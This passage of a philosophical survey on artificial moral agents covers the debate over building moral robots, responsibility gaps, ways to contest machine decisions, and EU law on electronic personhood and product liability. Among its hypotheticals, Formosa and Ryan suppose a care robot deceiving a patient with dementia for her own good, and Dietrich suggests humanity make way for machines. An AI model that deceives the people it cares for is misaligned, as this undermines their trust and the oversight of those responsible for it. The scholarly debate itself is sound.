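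Current systems provide much less evidence that such knowledge leads to good conduct. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call the models "deeply inconstant" and say that nobody yet knows how to turn their understanding into wise moral action. The large changes that Libert and colleagues produced by rewording a dilemma fit this description. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also don't expect the moral powers to emerge by themselves in later models. Developers would probably have to aim for them, with training and software that gave a system lasting memory and stable commitments. The current models' failures do support the premise about measurement, at least for conduct, because researchers can see how far the models fall short and whether new ones do better.

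The premise that only function matters is still disputed. Gudmunsen opens the thesis with a passage in which the philosopher John Searle allows that an artificial machine could think if it reproduced what causes thought in the brain, but denies that running the right program would be enough. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept that moral agency doesn't require biology and still deny that a robot could get it from software alone.

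Gudmunsen's own account of autonomy conflicts with the same premise. Ann and Beth function in the same way and differ only in their histories. If autonomy depends on history, engineers can't establish that a robot has it by testing the robot's behavior. They would have to trace how it acquired its values. Two robots that answered every question identically might still differ in whether they could be held responsible.

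## Whether to build moral robots and how to hold them responsible

Companies have to decide whether to give robots moral reasoning long before philosophers agree on whether that would make the robots moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons supporters had given for building such machines and rejected all of them. They concluded that supporters had to find better reasons, and that until then nobody should sell robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

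Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defended most of the reasons for building moral machines, but only for some machines. Poulsen and seven colleagues replied separately because they disagreed with one another, except for the Andersons, who wrote together. Some sided with the critics, but all eight think research on moral machines is worthwhile. The two sides are closer than they seem, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins had asked only for a halt to sales, partly to give academics time to study the problem.

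### Are moral machines inevitable?

Scheutz and others argue that robots are bound to enter places where moral problems arise, such as hospitals and homes, and will need moral reasoning there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that if being able to cause harm were enough to require moral reasoning, kettles and alarm clocks would need it too. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works in a nursing home, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. The operator still makes the decision and bears the responsibility.

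Fabio Fossa, one of the eight, answers that Corti proves little because it only helps a human operator. If an emergency service replaced its operators with a machine, the machine would take over their moral decisions. Its designers could make it wait whenever a moral question came up, but then it would no longer work on its own. Formosa and Ryan add that a driverless car about to crash has no time to consult anyone.

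The critics are right that moral machines are not inevitable, because nobody has to replace the human operators. Winfield agrees, and Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability would not be a reason to build moral machines. But Fossa is still right that anyone who automates the whole of a job involving moral decisions also automates those decisions, whether well or badly.

Winfield also thought it premature to halt sales, because nobody had begun to develop such machines commercially. That reason is now out of date because language models pick up a good deal of moral knowledge in training. A robot that runs on one can discuss right and wrong even if its maker only wanted it to carry things.

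### Is safety enough?

People usually make dangerous machines safe by adding guards and sensors, such as the sensor on a lift door, or by limiting where they use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the same methods are enough for robots. If safety is the aim, they say, people should call the machines "safe robots", because users may take the word "moral" to mean that a robot cares about them.

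Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which a safe robot would not be good enough, provided that it cannot sensibly leave the decision to a person:

- Someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing, as when a person has fallen into a river.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot nurse would if medicine ran short.
- Safety conflicts with something else that matters, as when a patient refuses medicine.

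Fossa gives an example of such a conflict. A gravely ill patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her robot carer keeps feeding her. The robot is safe because it never hurts her physically, but most people would think it was doing something terrible.

This is the supporters' best argument, but it shows only that some robots must respect values besides safety, not that they must reason about ethics. Designers could decide in advance that the robot stops feeding a competent patient who refuses. Alejandro Rosas, one of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks today's care robots need only rules of this kind, which link facts to actions and leave the ethical principles to the programmers. Rosas would similarly have driverless cars programmed to follow the law in a crash.

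Formosa and Ryan treat a car that counts pedestrians and swerves towards the smaller group as a simple explicit ethical agent. But if the manufacturer has already decided that only the number of people matters, it is hard to see what the car's own reasoning adds. Moral reasoning becomes useful when designers can't foresee the situations a robot will face.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with unforeseen cases by restricting where robots operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this does no harm because all it can do is play Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it never bumps into anyone. Driverless cars would need zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave human drivers, who are more dangerous,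 on the roads everywhere else, and that a person or an animal could still break into the zone. Envelopment is even less promising for a home-care robot, because it can't be kept apart from the unpredictable person it is there to help.

### Trust, and whether machines would do better

Some supporters hope that the public will trust robots more if robots have morals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whom the public would be trusting: the software, the designer or the process of development. Companies could publish how the software works, follow a code of conduct or have the process certified, and none of this requires a robot that reasons morally. They also find it inconsistent to claim both that robots need morals because robots are unpredictable and that people will trust them.

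Formosa and Ryan think people can trust machines, but concede that moral reasoning might make a machine less predictable. For example, a bomb with ethical constraints might not explode when it is supposed to if it detects a child, and a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for the patient's own good. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against building moral machines. Winfield points out that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the question. He expects trust to grow if a robot can tell its user what it would do when she forgets her medicine, and then does it.

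The critics have the stronger argument here. Later experiments found that robots can regain some trust by citing the norms they upheld, but a robot could cite norms without having weighed them.

The boldest claim is that machines would be better at morality than people. The philosopher Eric Dietrich even suggested that humanity should make way for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this claim assumes a known standard of moral truth. They add that good moral judgment may need emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines could get worse at making them.

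Requiring a known moral standard is too strict, because people can tell that a judge who refuses bribes is better than one who takes them, even if they haven't settled what moral truth is. Formosa and Ryan argue that a driver about to crash acts on instinct, whereas a car might have time to take moral considerations into account, which is better. But if the car weighs them badly, the result may be no better than instinct. Winfield, whose own robot switched between two stand-ins for people until it was too late to save either, calls it a fallacy that robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people.

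The concern about losing moral skills is more serious. Erica Neely, another of the eight, doubts that people would hand over all their moral decisions, just as they don't use a calculator for all their arithmetic. The comparison is not very reassuring, because many people who own calculators have become slow at sums. Formosa and Ryan accept the concern as a reason for caution, especially in care work, where carers exercise important moral skills. But they add that it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just to stay in practice.

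The critics also ask what a robot should do if an elderly person at home wants a fourth glass of wine. They argue that the question is hard enough to be a reason to keep robots out of such decisions. Neely replies that it depends on what the robot is for. If the person agreed to have it look after their health, it has some reason to refuse. If it only replaces the person's own hands, it should bring the wine, as a gripping tool would. In palliative care, the damage to the person's health would hardly matter. Neely's answer is convincing, and it suggests that hard cases don't count against moral reasoning in robots, since a fixed rule to always bring the wine, or never to, is also a moral choice.

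For *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Reiter, Norman and colleagues reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. They count one in favour of moral machines (Formosa and Ryan's), two against and seven neutral. The sample is small, a single reviewer chose it, and it includes little technical work, where one might expect more supporters.

Reiter and colleagues suggest that moral machines may be best suited to assisting human judgment. They also fear that machines could fix one set of values in place for generations, whereas human morality changes through debate. Assistance works well for Corti, which always has an operator to advise. But when a care robot is alone with a patient, the moral question it has to decide is often whether to involve anyone else.

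### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and it seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible. In a 2004 passage that Behdadi and Munthe quote, Andreas Matthias argued that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine cannot predict its behavior and so cannot be responsible for it.

Formosa and Ryan divide the problem into three worries. First, people may blame the robot when they should blame its maker, and experiments suggest that many are ready to do so. Second, there may be nobody fully to blame. Third, it is unclear how anyone could punish a robot. Formosa and Ryan think regulation can fill the gap in responsibility, for example by making manufacturers or owners responsible for driverless cars, or by making every user pay into an insurance scheme. They compare this to dog ownership, where an owner can be responsible for what a dog does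 without having full control over it.

Reiter and colleagues list four possible answers to the question of who should bear the responsibility:

- The developers, although they may have had no influence over the situation that forced the machine to choose.
- The owner, who would have been responsible without the machine and should not escape by using one.
- Nobody, which is unfair to victims.
- The state, which could pay for damage out of a tax on moral machines, but only once they were common and useful enough to justify the tax.

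Most of these schemes settle who pays but not who deserves blame. Danaher calls what remains a "retribution gap" because people want to see an individual punished, and an insurance payment doesn't satisfy that desire. Behdadi and Munthe discuss the proposal that designers, users and investors agree among themselves to take responsibility for a robot. They point out that if blame depends on what someone deserves, nobody can take over another agent's blame by agreeing to it. For example, if you steal a bicycle, you still deserve the blame even if a friend volunteers to take it.

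The responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, because a company can deserve blame for choosing to sell an unpredictable robot even if nobody deserves blame for the robot's particular decision. The hardest cases are those where a robot does harm even though everyone tested and supervised it carefully. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, as with many accidents, but the victim still needs compensation.

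### Letting robots into human practices

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about moral agency has become too confused to help with such decisions. Philosophers use the term in so many ways that they often argue about different things. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people should include robots in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility, rather than what makes something a moral agent. They call this the normative approach because it concerns what people ought to do.

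The answer could vary with the robot. People might treat a simple one like a trained dog and a very advanced one more like a growing child, who gets more responsibility over time. The decision would depend on how valuable the robot's work is, how much harm it could do, and how including it would affect people's relations with one another. Behdadi and Munthe admit that the line would be hard to draw. A rule strict enough to exclude every unsuitable robot may also exclude some people who belong, and loosening it to include all of them may let in some unsuitable robots.

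The normative approach is a sensible way to write policy, but it doesn't avoid the old question of whether a robot is a moral agent. Parents give a child more responsibility because the child understands more and can control itself better. Anyone deciding how far to include a robot will want to know whether it can also understand more and control itself better, which is a large part of what philosophers meant by the old question.

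Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that human practices of blame and praise already ask for less than philosophers suppose:

1. As the philosopher P. F. Strawson held, a responsible agent is a fitting target of responses such as resentment, blame and gratitude.
2. These responses mostly track behaviour, because people can't see motives and seldom ask about them unless something has gone wrong.
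3. They also mostly train behaviour, by making people want to avoid disapproval.
4. So they require only that someone can reliably behave according to moral norms.
5. A robot that could do this would be a responsible agent, and so a member of the moral community.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment isn't what made it wrong. In Gogoshin's view, the resentment's only direct influence on the man is to give him something unpleasant to avoid next time. He may keep his promises from then on without caring more than he did before about why he should.

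Gogoshin uses "moral autonomy" to mean being moved by moral reasons themselves, and thinks that many people lack it and robots don't need it. Gogoshin leaves open whether engineers can build robots that reliably follow moral rules, and does not argue that membership in the moral community would give robots the rights that people have.

Like Coeckelbergh, Gogoshin is too quick to infer what people care about from what they can see. If the friend learned that the man had missed the move because he was in hospital, the friend would stop resenting him, even though his absence had been just as inconvenient.

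Gogoshin's standard also has the odd consequence that the worst offenders would not be responsible, though they are the people others usually blame most. This follows because Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them.

Gogoshin accepts that blaming a robot would create a "blame vacuum", since the robot couldn't feel guilty and nobody could really forgive it, but argues that an agent can be responsible even when it makes no sense to blame it. Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", which are institutions that take responsibility when the wrongdoer cannot. These institutions would provide redress for the victim and help the wrongdoer make amends or improve. Gogoshin wants them for people too, including some who struggle with addiction or mental disorder. Robots might also learn from people's disapproval and do repair work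 that is too dangerous for humans.

These institutions are the most useful part of the proposal, but they don't depend on the rest of it. An institution could compensate a robot's victims and make sure the robot is corrected without counting it as a member of the moral community.

### Challenging a robot's decision

Accountability also requires a way to object. Aijaz (2024), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, offers a checklist for people who want to challenge a moral machine, with five grounds for complaint:

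- Ethical: the decision had bad consequences, or violated a right, a duty or an ethical principle.
- Epistemological: the machine relied on information that was false, incomplete or biased.
- Explainable: the machine can't adequately explain its decision.
- Empirical: the machine had the right information, but the result was not what anyone intended.
- Evaluative: people can't give the machine feedback, intervene or override it.

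In one of Aijaz's examples, a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module mistakes a pet turtle for a pest and injures it. The owner could object that the robot did harm, misidentified the animal and can't explain why it acted. The owner would also record how widely the problem reaches, from one person to the whole world, and whether it arose during design or after sale. Aijaz turns these answers into scores for the urgency of a complaint. Because the person complaining chooses the numbers, the scores can help organise one complaint but aren't a fair way to compare it with someone else's.

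Aijaz admits that people usually can't complain until a machine is already in use, that there may be no time to complain in a hospital or a war, and that a problem often gets attention only once it affects a whole community. The checklist also doesn't establish who must hear the complaint or what has to happen if it succeeds. Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important and wants human decisions to take precedence over the machine's, but that doesn't help when people disagree with each other, as when a patient refuses a pill and a nurse wants to insist.

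### Electronic persons and the law

The European Parliament once considered making robots themselves liable. According to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for its Legal Affairs Committee, a working group that the committee set up in 2015 delivered a draft report in May 2016. The draft introduced the term "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which might have to compensate for any damage they caused. The full Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), with recommendations to the European Commission.

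FIAMC's *Robots*, a summary on the website of a federation of Catholic doctors, reports that the committee's members wanted compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for accidents caused by driverless cars. They also thought that electronic personality, a new legal status for robots, deserved consideration in the long term.

Legal personality doesn't require a mind. Companies are legal persons, which allows them to own property, owe money and appear in court. So a legislature could make a robot a legal person without believing it was a moral agent, but it would need a practical reason. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* similarly argues that someone can construct a theory on which robots are moral agents without giving anyone a reason to adopt it.

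The obvious practical reason to make a robot a legal person would be to help the people it harms, but a robot can pay them only if somebody has given it money or insurance, and the law can require insurance without making the robot a person. Legal personhood could even make victims worse off. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a taxi had hit a pedestrian. The taxi's owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that the pedestrian's complaint, as it stood, did not justify making the owner pay personally. A manufacturer could try something similar by making each robot a separate legal person with few assets.

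In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission against electronic personality. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality suited robots. If robots had the status of natural persons, they might acquire human rights. The company model didn't fit either, because people always direct a company. The Commission did not take up the idea. In the United States, Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

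EU law has instead extended manufacturers' liability. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

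This closes much of the responsibility gap over payment, because a manufacturer can't escape liability by saying that the robot taught itself. Some of the gap remains, because manufacturers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue people whose carelessness with AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

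Suppose the care robot accepts a patient's refusal of a heart pill, and the patient is in hospital by morning. Behdadi and Munthe would want people to have decided beforehand which refusals the robot could handle alone, perhaps those of painkillers but not heart drugs. Using Aijaz's checklist, the patient's daughter could object that the robot never found out about the nausea and that no nurse had a chance to intervene. Gogoshin would have an institution compensate the patient and make sure the robot did better next time, without expecting the robot to feel guilty. A claim under the directive would be less certain to succeed, because the patient would have to show that the robot was defective, and a robot that respects a competent adult's decision may be working as it should.
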